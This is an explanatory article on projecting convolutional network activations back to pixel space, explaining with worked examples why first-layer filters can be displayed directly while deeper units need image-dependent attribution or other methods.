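# Projecting convolutional network activations back to pixels: why it is simple in the first layer and hard in deeper ones

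## What does it mean to project an activation back to pixels?

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers to produce a short list of numbers, usually a probability for each of a set of classes. The layers in between also produce numbers, called activations, and a large network can produce more than a million of them for a single photograph. Projecting an activation back to pixels means making an image that represents it, because the number alone means little to a person. Researchers use these images to find out what a network has learned, and sometimes to correct its design.

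Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wrote that visualisation was common but mostly confined to the first layer, "where projections to pixel space are possible", and that this was not the case in higher layers. Fleuret, in *Looking at parameters*, a handout for a deep learning course, similarly advises students that displaying a network's filters as images is reasonable in the first layer but much less so in later ones. Whether the 2013 claim is true depends on what counts as a projection, which depends on how the layers work.

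### The parts of a convolutional network

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, which record the red, green and blue light at every pixel. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, spread over 1,000 classes.

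The first operation is a convolution. A filter, or kernel, is a small array of weights, which are numbers learned in training. The layer places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, and adds up the products, usually along with a constant called the bias, to get one output number. It then repeats this at the next position until the filter has covered the image. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that, unlike a general weighted sum over all the pixels, a convolution computes each output from only a few inputs and uses the same weights at every location.

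The outputs of one filter form a grid called a feature map. A unit is one entry in that grid, and its activation is the value it takes for a particular image. Much of the literature calls units "neurons". All the units in a feature map apply the same filter, each at a different position.

Zeiler and Fergus's first layer has 96 filters, each 7 pixels high and 7 wide. A filter covers all three colour channels at once, so it holds 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. It moves two pixels at a time, and the length of this step is the stride. For an input *i* pixels wide, a filter *k* wide, a stride *s* and a border of *p* zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin give the width of the output as

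o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The first-layer maps are 110 by 110, which fits a border of one pixel: (224 + 2 − 7) / 2 is 109.5, which rounds down to 109, and adding one gives 110. With 96 maps of that size, the layer has about 1.16 million units.

Each of these numbers then goes through a rectifier, or ReLU, the function max(*z*, 0). Positive values pass unchanged and negative ones become zero.

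The next step, pooling, shrinks the feature maps. It slides a window over each map and replaces the numbers inside the window with a single number. Max pooling keeps the largest value and average pooling takes the mean, so a window that holds 0, 1, 2 and 5 yields 5 under max pooling and 2 under average pooling. Zeiler and Fergus take the maximum over 3 by 3 regions with a stride of 2, so neighbouring windows overlap slightly and the maps shrink from 110 by 110 to 55 by 55. Pooling also makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image, because the largest value can move within a window without changing the result. In the first two layers, a further step called contrast normalisation rescales the responses across the feature maps.

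The second layer repeats the sequence with the 96 pooled maps as its input channels. Each filter is 5 by 5 and spans all 96 maps, so it has 2,400 weights, which multiply values in the pooled maps rather than pixels.

| Layer | Filters | Filter size | Stride | Feature maps | Maps after pooling | Receptive field, before pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 7 × 7 | 2 | 110 × 110 | 55 × 55 | 7 pixels across |
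| 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 26 × 26 | 13 × 13 | 27 |
| 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 13 × 13 | no pooling | 75 |
| 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 13 × 13 | no pooling | 107 |
| 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 13 × 13 | 6 × 6 | 139 |

Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each follow the fifth layer, and every unit in them takes input from the whole layer below. A final step turns the results into class probabilities.

The last column of the table gives the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a unit. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width from the sizes and strides of the layers:

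r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier steps).

Pooling widens a unit's receptive field, just as a filter does. A first-layer unit in Zeiler and Fergus's network depends on a patch 7 pixels across. Pooling over 3 by 3 regions adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 pixels, because neighbouring first-layer units sit two pixels apart, and this brings the width to 11. The second-layer filter adds (5 − 1) × 4 = 16, for a total of 27. By the fifth layer the field is 139 pixels across, well over half the width of the image. Any picture of a fifth-layer unit therefore has to cover a large area, even though the unit's filter is only 3 by 3.

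### Backpropagation to the weights and to the image

A network learns its weights through backpropagation. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with the correct labels and computes a number, the loss, which grows as the predictions get worse. Backpropagation then computes how fast the loss would change with each weight. It works backward from the last layer using the chain rule, which says that the rate of change across several steps is the product of the rates across the individual steps. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new images.

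The chain rule applies to pixel values as well as weights, because both enter the first layer's sums. To make a picture, researchers hold the weights fixed and compute how fast the activation a of one unit, rather than the loss, changes with each pixel value xᵢ. These rates, ∂a/∂xᵢ, form the gradient of the activation with respect to the image. The gradient has one number per pixel and colour channel, so a program can display it as an image after rescaling the numbers to a visible range. It is zero outside the unit's receptive field.

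Suppose a first-layer unit computes h = max(3x − 1, 0) from a single pixel *x*, and a second-layer unit computes a = 2h. At x = 1, h is 2 and a is 4. The upper step has a rate of 2, the rectifier a rate of 1 (its input is positive) and the lower filter a rate of 3, so the gradient of a with respect to x is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. Raising the pixel from 1 to 1.01 therefore raises the activation from 4 to 4.06. In a full network, many paths lead from a pixel to a unit, and backpropagation adds up the products along all of them. A rectifier with a negative input has a rate of 0. Max pooling has a rate of 1 for the largest value in the window and 0 for the rest.

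### Three meanings of projection

Activations can be viewed without projecting them back to pixels. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, displays the feature maps themselves as pictures. For a photograph of a cat, one of the 32 first-layer maps in its small network appears to pick out diagonal edges. Such a map shows where in the image a filter responded and how strongly, but not what it responded to. A reader can often guess that in the first layer, but guessing is hard in a deep layer, where a map may be only 13 numbers across. A projection is supposed to show in pixels what the filter responded to, and authors have meant at least three different things by the term.

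Projecting an activation back to pixels can mean making a picture of the pattern a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes this as generating examples of what a network, or part of one, is looking for. In the first layer, the filter may itself serve as this picture. For later layers, the usual approach is activation maximisation, in which a program starts from random noise and uses the gradient to alter the image until the chosen unit responds strongly. Because the picture depends on the unit and not on the image the network receives, two people who study the same unit with different photographs should in principle get the same picture.

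An attribution picture, by contrast, marks the pixels that drove one unit's activation on one given image, so the same unit gets a different picture for a different image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) defines attribution as assigning an importance score to each input feature, such as a pixel, to explain a prediction. The definition also applies to a unit inside the network. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) describe the common procedure, which starts from the activation of interest, works out how much each unit in the next lower layer contributed to it, and continues downwards until every pixel has a value.

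Attribution is also ambiguous, because there are two reasonable ways to measure how much a pixel mattered. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0 and a weight of 5. Its contribution to the activation (weight times value) is 0, but its gradient is high, because brightening it slightly would raise the activation five times as much as brightening a pixel with a weight of 1 by the same amount.

The remaining sense is reconstruction, also called inversion, which means recovering an image from the activations. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey of visualisation methods, describes the purpose of reconstruction as revealing what image information a layer preserves. Reconstruction normally starts from a whole layer, since a single activation could not determine the image's 150,528 pixel values. Depth might matter here because a deep layer can hold far fewer numbers than the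 image. After pooling, the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network holds 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers, nearly twice as many as the image, while the fifth holds 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216.

For a unit that computes a plain weighted sum of pixels, a = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, the three kinds of picture nearly agree. Among all images with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one that excites the unit most is proportional to the weights *w*. The gradient is *w* for every image. The reconstruction from the activation alone, taken as the smallest image that would produce it (again by the sum of squares), is (a − b)w/‖w‖², which is also a multiple of *w*. Pattern, gradient and reconstruction are therefore the same picture at different contrasts. A first-layer unit behaves this way whenever its sum is positive, because the rectifier then leaves the sum unchanged. However, the contributions wᵢxᵢ still vary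 with the image, and a reconstruction from all 96 first-layer maps together would resemble the photograph rather than any one filter.

In deeper layers, the pictures no longer agree. A unit might respond to a dog's head whether it faces left or right. A pattern picture for that unit might show either head, or a blend of the two. Attribution for a photograph of a left-facing dog would mark parts of that dog, perhaps the eyes and muzzle, but wouldn't show that the unit also responds to right-facing heads. A reconstruction from the unit's whole layer might include the grass behind the dog, even though the grass doesn't affect this unit. Each picture is correct, but a reader who mistakes one kind for another will draw a false conclusion from it.

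*Locality Guided Neural Networks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rightly warns that attributions can mislead because they depend on particular examples and so may show only part of what a neuron responds to. Its further criticism, that attribution shows only a correlation between image and activation, seems too harsh, at least for the gradient, which describes how the activation would change if a pixel changed.

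*Feature Visualization* notes that the field's terminology is not standardised and that attribution has also been called "feature visualization". Grün and colleagues use that name for the whole subject, and their "Input Reconstruction" class combines images optimised to excite one unit with images recovered from a whole representation, which the 2018 survey treats separately. Zeiler and Fergus describe one method in all three senses: the deconvolutional network, which carries an activation down through the layers in reverse. They first say it reveals the stimuli that excite a feature map, then that it shows what input pattern caused a given activation, and they call the resulting pictures reconstructions. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* lists the method among the early approaches to attribution. Attribution is the better description, since Zeiler and Fergus themselves say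 that the path back to pixels uses settings specific to the input image.

When Zeiler and Fergus first denied that projection to pixels is possible in higher layers, their claim is best read as one about weights. In the first layer a person can read the picture directly off the weights, but higher layers have no fixed set of pixel weights to read. As a claim about attribution, the denial would be false, because the same paper displays projections from layers two to five. Nor can it mean that no pattern picture exists for a higher layer, since they cite work from 2009 in which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues searched for a unit's optimal stimulus. They object that this search needs careful initialisation and gives no information about the unit's invariances, the changes in the image that don't affect its response. The version they published in 2014 is closer to the narrower claim about weights.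 In it they no longer deny that projection is possible in higher layers, and write instead that "alternate methods must be used".

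## Why can first-layer filters be shown directly as images?

A first-layer unit takes its input straight from the pixels. Write the pixel values under the filter as one long list *x*, and the filter's weights as a list *w* in the same order. Before the ReLU, the unit's response is

a = w · x + b,

where w · x is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ and *b* is the bias. For any response of this form, three different calculations lead back to a picture of *w*.

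### Three routes to the same picture

The first calculation is the gradient of the response with respect to the patch, which is *w* for every image. If pixel *i* rises by a small amount ε and the other pixels stay the same, the response rises by wᵢε whatever the patch contains, so ∂a/∂xᵢ = wᵢ. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start with this linear case in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* before turning to deep networks, and note that in this case the magnitude of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel.

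We can also look for the patch that excites the unit most. No patch is the strongest unless we limit the pixel values, because doubling them all doubles w · x. The usual limit is a fixed length ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The product w · x equals ‖w‖‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between *w* and *x* when the two lists are treated as arrows. A cosine is never more than 1 (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality), and it reaches 1 only when *x* is a positive multiple of *w*. Among patches of equal length, a scaled copy of the filter therefore produces the strongest response. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe a first-layer neuron as most active when the input looks like its weights, which is right as long as the length is fixed. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the best patch is a higher-contrast version of the filter, with every positively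 weighted pixel at its maximum and every negatively weighted one at its minimum.

The last route sends a signal from the unit back down to the pixels. Suppose a feature map is zero everywhere except at one unit, which holds the value *g*. The backward step, a transposed convolution, adds gwᵢ to each pixel *i* in that unit's patch, where wᵢ is the filter's weight for that pixel. This draws the filter at the unit's position with its contrast scaled by *g*. The filter appears in its original orientation, even though Zeiler and Fergus describe this step as flipping each filter vertically and horizontally. For example, take a one-dimensional filter with weights 1, 2, 3, and let unit 3 read pixels 3, 4 and 5. A signal of 1 at unit 3 adds 1, 2 and 3 to those pixels, in that order. The flip appears only in the order of the weights used to compute a single pixel. Pixel 5 receives 3 times the signal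 of unit 3, 2 times that of unit 4 and 1 times that of unit 5. When several neighbouring units send signals at once, their copies of the filter overlap and add up, so the result may not look like the filter.

A ReLU after the sum changes little. The gradient is still *w* when *a* is positive and zero when *a* is negative, so each unit still has only one picture, and the input image only determines whether it appears.

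### A worked patch

For example, a 3-by-3-pixel grey-scale filter with the weights −1, 0, 1 in each row and a bias of −1 responds to an edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right. Pixel values can be negative here because networks often receive images with the average image subtracted, as Zeiler and Fergus's network does. A negative pixel is darker than average. Each patch below has three identical rows.

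| Each row of the patch | Response *a* | After the ReLU | Gradient after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 5 | 5 | *w* |
| −1.58, 0, 1.58 | 8.49 | 8.49 | *w* |
| 0, 2, 4 | 11 | 11 | *w* |
| 2, 1, 0 | −7 | 0 | blank |

The first patch has a length of √15 and the filter a length of √6, so no patch of that length can give a response above √6 × √15 − 1 = 8.49. The second patch, which is the filter multiplied by 1.58, reaches that maximum. The third patch is the first at twice the contrast, so it looks no more like the filter than the first does, yet it gives a stronger response than the second. A strong response is therefore weak evidence of a close match. The fourth patch is the first one reversed.

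Raising the top right pixel of the first patch from 2 to 2.1 raises the response from 5 to 5.1. The same change to the third patch raises its response from 11 to 11.1. Projecting the first patch's response of 5 back through the filter produces rows of −5, 0, 5.

This argument applies to any layer that computes weighted sums of pixels, whether or not it is convolutional. It therefore also covers the patch embeddings at the start of a vision transformer, an image network built mainly on attention.

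### From weights to colours

A first-layer filter has three channels because the image has three, so its weights at each position can be shown as amounts of red, green and blue. Selvaraju's lecture slides, *Visualizing CNNs*, display the first layers of several well-known networks this way. One version of AlexNet, the network that made convolutional networks popular for ImageNet, has 64 filters of 3 × 11 × 11 weights, which become 64 colour pictures 11 pixels across. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, two later designs, each have 64 filters of 3 × 7 × 7. A filter over 16 feature maps would have 16 channels, which do not correspond to red, green and blue.

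Weights can be negative but screen brightness can't, so a program has to shift and rescale the weights to display them. A suitable formula is w / (2 max|w|) + ½. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses it for images projected back to pixel space. If the largest absolute weight is 1, the formula maps −1 to 0 (black), 0 to ½ (mid-grey) and 1 to 1 (white). Mid-grey therefore marks pixels with no effect on the response, and black marks pixels where extra light lowers it. In a colour filter, a position with weights of 1 for red, 0 for green and −1 for blue appears orange.

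The formula divides each filter by its own largest weight, so even a filter whose weights are all close to zero would appear at full contrast. Comparing the strength of filters requires one scale for the whole layer.

### What the displays show

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) describes most first-layer filters as either colour blobs or Gabor filters, which are light and dark stripes at one orientation that fade towards the sides. These are so common in networks trained on natural images that, according to the paper, anything else raises suspicion of a software bug or badly chosen training settings. Even a small network for handwritten digits has similar filters. Fleuret displays the 32 first-layer filters of a version of LeNet, each 5 by 5, and they look like edges in various orientations.

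Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, found the same two families in the first layer of every vision model they had looked at, though InceptionV1's were "messy". They suspect this is because too little of the gradient reached the early layers during training. They also noticed that Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, one the negative of the other. This may be useful because one filter can respond to an edge that the other misses. In the worked example, the reversed edge gave −7, which the ReLU turned into 0, but a second filter with rows of 1, 0, −1 and the same bias would respond to it with 5.

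Displaying the filters can also expose faults. Zeiler and Fergus saw during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest, so they scaled any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1 back to that value. They also saw "dead" filters with no distinct structure in the first layer of an earlier ImageNet network, and then redesigned the layer.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, replaced this inspection by eye with measurements on more than 1.4 billion 3 by 3 filters from 647 trained networks. They counted each input channel's nine weights as a separate filter and called it sparse if all nine were close to zero, because such a filter produces a nearly empty feature map. An average of 12% of filters were sparse across layers of all depths. They also tested for layers full of near-copies of the same filter, and for layers whose weights were unrelated to their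 neighbours, which is a sign of too little training.

### Small filters and common shapes

An 11 by 11 filter has room for several stripes, but a 3 by 3 filter has room for little more than a single light-to-dark step or a patch of colour. Many successful networks use 3 by 3 filters in the first layer, and although the derivation still holds for them, each picture has only nine pixels. Filter size may not be the only obstacle to seeing oriented patterns in the first layer. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) cites earlier studies in which strongly oriented filters typically appear only after the first layer, and in one network the edge filters appear only in the third.

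Clear pictures are also weaker evidence of what a network has learned about objects than they seem. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured the energy profile of a network's first-layer filters, which is how strongly the filters as a whole respond to coarse, medium and fine detail. They averaged (w · uᵢ)² over all the filters w, where the uᵢ are the principal components of the training patches, ordered roughly from coarse patterns to fine ones. VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs from different random starting weights had profiles that correlated at 0.99. When Chowers and Weiss replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn about objects, the profile still correlated at 0.90 with that of normally trained networks. When they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only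 the rest, deep networks performed about as well as when every layer was trained.

The frozen-layer result is stronger evidence against reading the displays as a list of what the network needs. The random-label result shows only that the balance of coarse and fine detail does not depend on the labels. The individual edge filters might still change with the labels, because two sets of filters can share an energy profile and look quite different.

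Chowers and Weiss trace the profile to the statistics of photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and in their data the correlation was still above 0.5 at a distance of 10 pixels. After a trained first layer, it fell to about 0.2. The filters approximately whiten the image, meaning they respond less to the kinds of variation that are largest in the input and so remove much of the correlation.

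### A filter is not the pattern it detects

Correlated pixels create a deeper problem for the reader of a filter display. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described it for brain recordings, with an example that works just as well with two pixels. The first pixel holds a signal *s* plus a distractor *d*, and the second holds only the distractor:

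x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The distractor might be the general brightness of the scene. If s = 1 and d = 5, the pixels are 6 and 5. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Displayed as an image, this filter is a white pixel beside a black one and looks like an edge detector. But only the first pixel contains the signal, and the second has a weight so that the distractor cancels out.

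Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) the filter and (1, 0) the pattern. The filter is the set of weights that extracts the signal, and the pattern is how strongly the signal appears in each pixel. Kindermans and colleagues use the same example to show that the distractor largely determines the filter's direction. If the distractor enters the two pixels as (1, −1) instead of (1, 1), the right weights become (1, 1), and the filter's image becomes two white pixels even though the signal hasn't changed.

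To get from filter to pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply the filter by the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the pixels vary together over many images. If the signal and distractor are independent, with variances σₛ² and σ_d², then

Σw = (σₛ² + σ_d² − σ_d², σ_d² − σ_d²) = (σₛ², 0),

which is the pattern (1, 0) times a constant. Filter and pattern are guaranteed to match only if Σ is isotropic, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) puts it, meaning that the pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable. Photographs are far from that. Their coarse variations are much larger than their fine ones, and multiplying by Σ amplifies the coarse part of a filter, so the pattern behind a sharp edge filter is probably a blurrier picture than the filter itself.

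The derivation still holds. In the example, darkening the second pixel does raise the response, and the filter (1, −1) describes exactly what the unit computes. But it is a mistake to read the filter as a picture of what the unit detects. The gradient, the strongest stimulus and the transposed convolution all return *w*, so using any of them would not correct this mistake.

Kindermans and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters in VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they used a candidate direction to estimate the signal in the unit's input, subtracted the estimate, and measured how well a weighted sum of the remainder could predict the unit's output. If the direction is good, the remainder predicts the output poorly. In the two-pixel case, subtracting along the filter leaves (d + s/2, d + s/2), which still varies with the signal, whereas subtracting along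 the pattern leaves (d, d).

In the first layer, the filters removed some of the information, and Kindermans and colleagues conclude that filters and patterns are similar there. In higher layers, the filters did little better than random directions. Patterns estimated from data did much better in every layer, partly because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from the same criterion they used for scoring. That problem does not affect the comparison between filters and random directions, but this comparison concerns each unit's immediate inputs, which above the first layer are feature maps rather than pixels.

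## What goes wrong from the second layer on?

A second-layer filter has one channel for every first-layer feature map, so it can't be shown as a colour image, which has only three channels. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, each second-layer filter has 96 channels of 5 by 5 weights. A program could print each channel as a grey-scale picture, but the layer's 256 filters would produce 24,576 pictures. Each would show how much weight a filter gives to one first-layer feature at 25 positions, which means little unless the reader knows what that feature is.

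*Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article about the inner layers of InceptionV1, uses matrix factorisation to approximate many channels as mixtures of three, which can then be shown as red, green and blue. The resulting pictures show some spatial structure, such as horizontal bands in the last layers, but according to the article, they reveal little about what the weights do in the network as a whole. The article therefore also labels each input channel with a picture of what that channel responds to. For a second-layer filter, the labels could be the first-layer filters themselves, which an older method combines into one image.

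### Adding up first-layer filters

Suppose a second-layer unit gives weight vₖ to the first-layer unit whose filter is wₖ. The older method draws

p = Σ vₖwₖ,

the sum of the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its weight. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, applied it to a deep belief network, an early kind of layered network that learns without labels. Their network read patches of photographs 14 pixels across and had 400 first-layer units and 200 second-layer units, with no convolution or pooling. Some of the sums looked like longer contours, and others like corners or junctions. To compare the units with cells in the visual cortex, they also measured responses to pairs of lines meeting at various angles. The four units whose results they display responded most when the lines matched the first-layer filters with the largest weights, so for those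 units the sums were a fair guide.

In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), Lee, Grosse and colleagues made the same kind of picture for a convolutional network with pooling. The network had 24 first-layer filters and 100 second-layer filters.

The method would be exact if the network computed nothing but weighted sums. In that case

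a = Σ vₖ(wₖ · x) = (Σ vₖwₖ) · x = p · x,

so *p* would be the unit's true pixel weights. The same argument works for any number of layers, which means depth alone doesn't prevent a unit from having a fixed picture. The trouble comes from the operations between the weighted sums.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues raise three objections to the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). There is no clear rule for how many filters to include (they chose 100 by eye), keeping only the most strongly weighted filters ignores the rest of the layer, and the sum leaves out the nonlinearities. Including every filter would answer the first two objections but not the third.

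They also explain when skipping the nonlinearities does little harm. Their first-layer units use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, instead of a ReLU. The gradient of the second-layer unit is then Σ vₖsₖ(x)wₖ, where sₖ(x) is the slope of the curve for unit *k* on the image *x*. If no unit is at a flat end of the curve, the gradient points in roughly the same direction as *p*. Skipping a ReLU can do more harm because its slope is either 1 or 0, so the filter of any unit that is off drops out of the gradient.

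The sum of the filters feeding a unit can be blank even when the unit responds strongly. Suppose two first-layer units have the filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each followed by a ReLU, and a second-layer unit adds their outputs. The second-layer unit then computes |x₁ − x₂|, the size of the difference between the two pixels. It gives 3 for both (3, 0) and (0, 3), yet the two filters sum to (0, 0), a uniform grey. Its gradient is (1, −1) on the first image and (−1, 1) on the second. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues noticed in their survey of early vision that opposite filters like these are common in real first layers.

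*Visualizing Weights* reports this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1. The article uses "expanded weights", which extend the sum across several layers by ignoring each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. One unit detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. In its expanded weights, fine-texture detectors two layers down appear to have no influence on it, but they excite it in some contexts and inhibit it in others. For a different unit, expanded weights were useful and showed a preference for an absence of colour at the centre. One remedy the article suggests for the misleading cases is to look at the gradient for a particular example.

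### Two images, one activation

An example with a row of five pixels shows what the gradient adds and what it leaves undetermined. The first layer has one filter, (1, −1), so response *i* is pixel *i* minus pixel *i* + 1. The responses go through a ReLU, then max pooling over responses 1 and 2 and over responses 3 and 4. A second-layer unit adds the two pooled values.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
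| Pixels | 0, 3, 0, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| Responses | −3, 3, −2, 2 | 3, −2, 2, 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 3, 0, 2, 0 |
| After max pooling | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Activation | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 0, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 0 |

Image B is image A shifted one pixel to the left. In A, pooling keeps responses 2 and 4, so near this image the activation is (x₂ − x₃) + (x₄ − x₅), which gives the gradient in the table. In B, pooling keeps responses 1 and 3, so the activation is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₄). The two gradients have opposite signs at pixels 2, 3 and 4. Raising pixel 2 by 0.1 raises the activation to 5.1 in A and lowers it to 4.9 in B.

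Someone who knows all the weights, the activation of 5, and even the pooled values of 3 and 2 still can't tell which picture to draw.

Averaging the two gradients gives (½, 0, 0, 0, −½), which removes the three middle pixels. Adding up filters gives the same picture here if we ignore the ReLU and replace each maximum with an average. Used as a linear formula, this picture predicts an activation of 0 for A and 1.5 for B, but both activations are 5.

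Averaging the images fails too. The average of A and B is the image (1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0), whose responses are 0, 0.5, 0 and 1, so the activation is only 1.5. A plain weighted sum of pixels always responds to the average of two images with the average of its two responses, but this unit responds well to either image and poorly to their average.

The unit also has more than one strongest image, whereas a first-layer filter has only one. Among images of equal length, multiples of A's gradient, of B's gradient and of (1, −1, 0, 1, −1) all produce the maximum activation.

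### Effective weights

The gradients in the table are the unit's effective weights, the pixel weights that reproduce its response near one image. We can find them by replacing each nonlinear operation with the multiplication it performs on that image. A ReLU multiplies a value by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise. Max pooling selects one value, so it also amounts to multiplying by ones and zeros. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) writes the maximum of two numbers as multiplication by the row (1 0) when the first is at least as large as the second, and by (0 1) otherwise.

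Once the ones and zeros are in place, the whole calculation is a product of matrices. For the five-pixel unit,

w(x) = v P(x) D(x) F.

Here *F* holds the four copies of the filter, one per row, D(x) the ReLU's ones and zeros, P(x) the pooling selections and v = (1, 1) the second-layer weights. For image A, the product adds the second and fourth rows of *F*:

(0, 1, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) = (0, 1, −1, 1, −1).

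*Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025) calls a product of this kind the effective weight matrix, and *Mad Max* (2018) gives the version for a convolutional network with ReLUs, max pooling and biases. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) explains the effective weights in terms of single connections. They come from multiplying the weights along each path through the active units and adding the products, as in backpropagation.

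In general, the activation of any unit in such a network is

a(x) = w(x) · x + b(x).

The constant b(x) collects the biases that reach the unit, and it also depends on the image. If the five-pixel filter had a bias of −1, image A would give 5 − 2 = 3, because both pooled values would include the bias. The image (0, 3, 0, 0, 0) would give 3 − 1 = 2, because its second pooled value would be zero and would contribute no bias.

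w(x) doesn't change as long as the same ReLUs are on and the same responses are the largest. In image A, raising the first pixel from 0 has no effect until it passes 6. Then response 1 becomes larger than response 2, and the effective weights become (1, −1, 0, 1, −1). With the pixel at 7, the activation is 6.

The space of all images therefore divides into flat-sided regions, and the unit has one set of effective weights in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) calls such functions piecewise affine and notes that convolution, average pooling and max pooling are all examples. The five-pixel unit has nine regions, because each of its two pooled values can come from the first response, the second response, or be zero.

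A real second-layer unit has far more possibilities. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, it takes 2,400 pooled values as input, each of which is either zero or a copy of one of nine first-layer responses. That allows at most 10²⁴⁰⁰ combinations, many of which are impossible because the pooling windows overlap and the responses share pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues approximate a deep network's class score near a given image with a linear function, the first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the gradient at that image. For a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, this linear function is exact throughout a region around the image, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) points out. It is only an approximation for networks that use sigmoids or Zeiler and Fergus's contrast normalisation, which rescales each response by an amount that depends on other responses.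 Even where the linear function is exact, it may not hold once the image changes enough to leave the region, which may be small.

### What each operation loses

An operation in the network can complicate projection back to pixels by discarding information, so that different inputs give the same output, or by making the effective weights depend on the image. Some operations do only one.

| Operation | What it discards | Do the effective weights depend on the image? |
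|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | position of the largest value, and all smaller values | yes |
| Average pooling | differences within the window | no |
| Stride above 1 | the responses it skips | no |
| ReLU | negative values | yes |
| Channel mixing | how much each feature map contributed | no |

Max pooling is insensitive to small shifts because it discards information, which is also why images A and B give the same activation. The pooled values 3 and 2 could also come from the responses 3, 1, 2, 2, or from many others. Max pooling makes the projected picture depend on the image even without a ReLU. Removing the ReLU wouldn't change the pooled values, activations or gradients for either A or B.

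Average pooling applies the same weights to every input, as *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) notes when it writes out each layer as a matrix. Average pooling does lose detail, since windows holding (0, 3), (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) all become 1.5. But a network of only convolutions and average pooling would still give every unit a fixed picture at any depth.

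Even with average pooling in place of max pooling, the five-pixel unit would need separate pictures for images A and B, because the ReLU is still there. Both images would give 2.5, and their gradients would be half those in the table (counting a response of exactly zero as off).

A stride of 2 skips every other position. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) likens replacing a pooling layer with a longer stride in the preceding layer to pooling that considers only the top-left response in each window. If the five-pixel unit kept responses 1 and 3 instead of pooling, it would give 0 for A and 5 for B. A stride can therefore make a unit very sensitive to a one-pixel shift, whereas max pooling made it insensitive.

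Samples that are too far apart can also produce false patterns, called aliasing. Zeiler and Fergus saw these in pictures of AlexNet's second layer and traced them to the stride of 4 in its first layer. They shortened the stride to 2 and the filters from 11 pixels to 7. The pictures became cleaner and the network classified images more accurately, but because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much the stride contributed.

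In the first layer, a ReLU could only show or hide a unit's one picture. Above that layer it decides which filters take part in the picture. It also erases the difference between −3 and −0.1, since both become 0. A layer can avoid this loss by learning filters in opposite pairs, because

max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z,

so the two outputs together preserve the original value. The pair still doesn't give the unit above a fixed picture. The unit that computed |x₁ − x₂| had exactly such a pair below it, and its effective weights changed sign with the image.

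The problem therefore arises even without pooling. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) analyses networks without pooling, and these still divide the space of images into regions according to which ReLUs are on. Springenberg and colleagues ran into the problem in practice with a network that used strides instead of pooling. They could visualise the first three layers without an input image, but the same procedure gave no sharp, recognisable structure in higher layers. They concluded that units there are too invariant for any single image to represent them.

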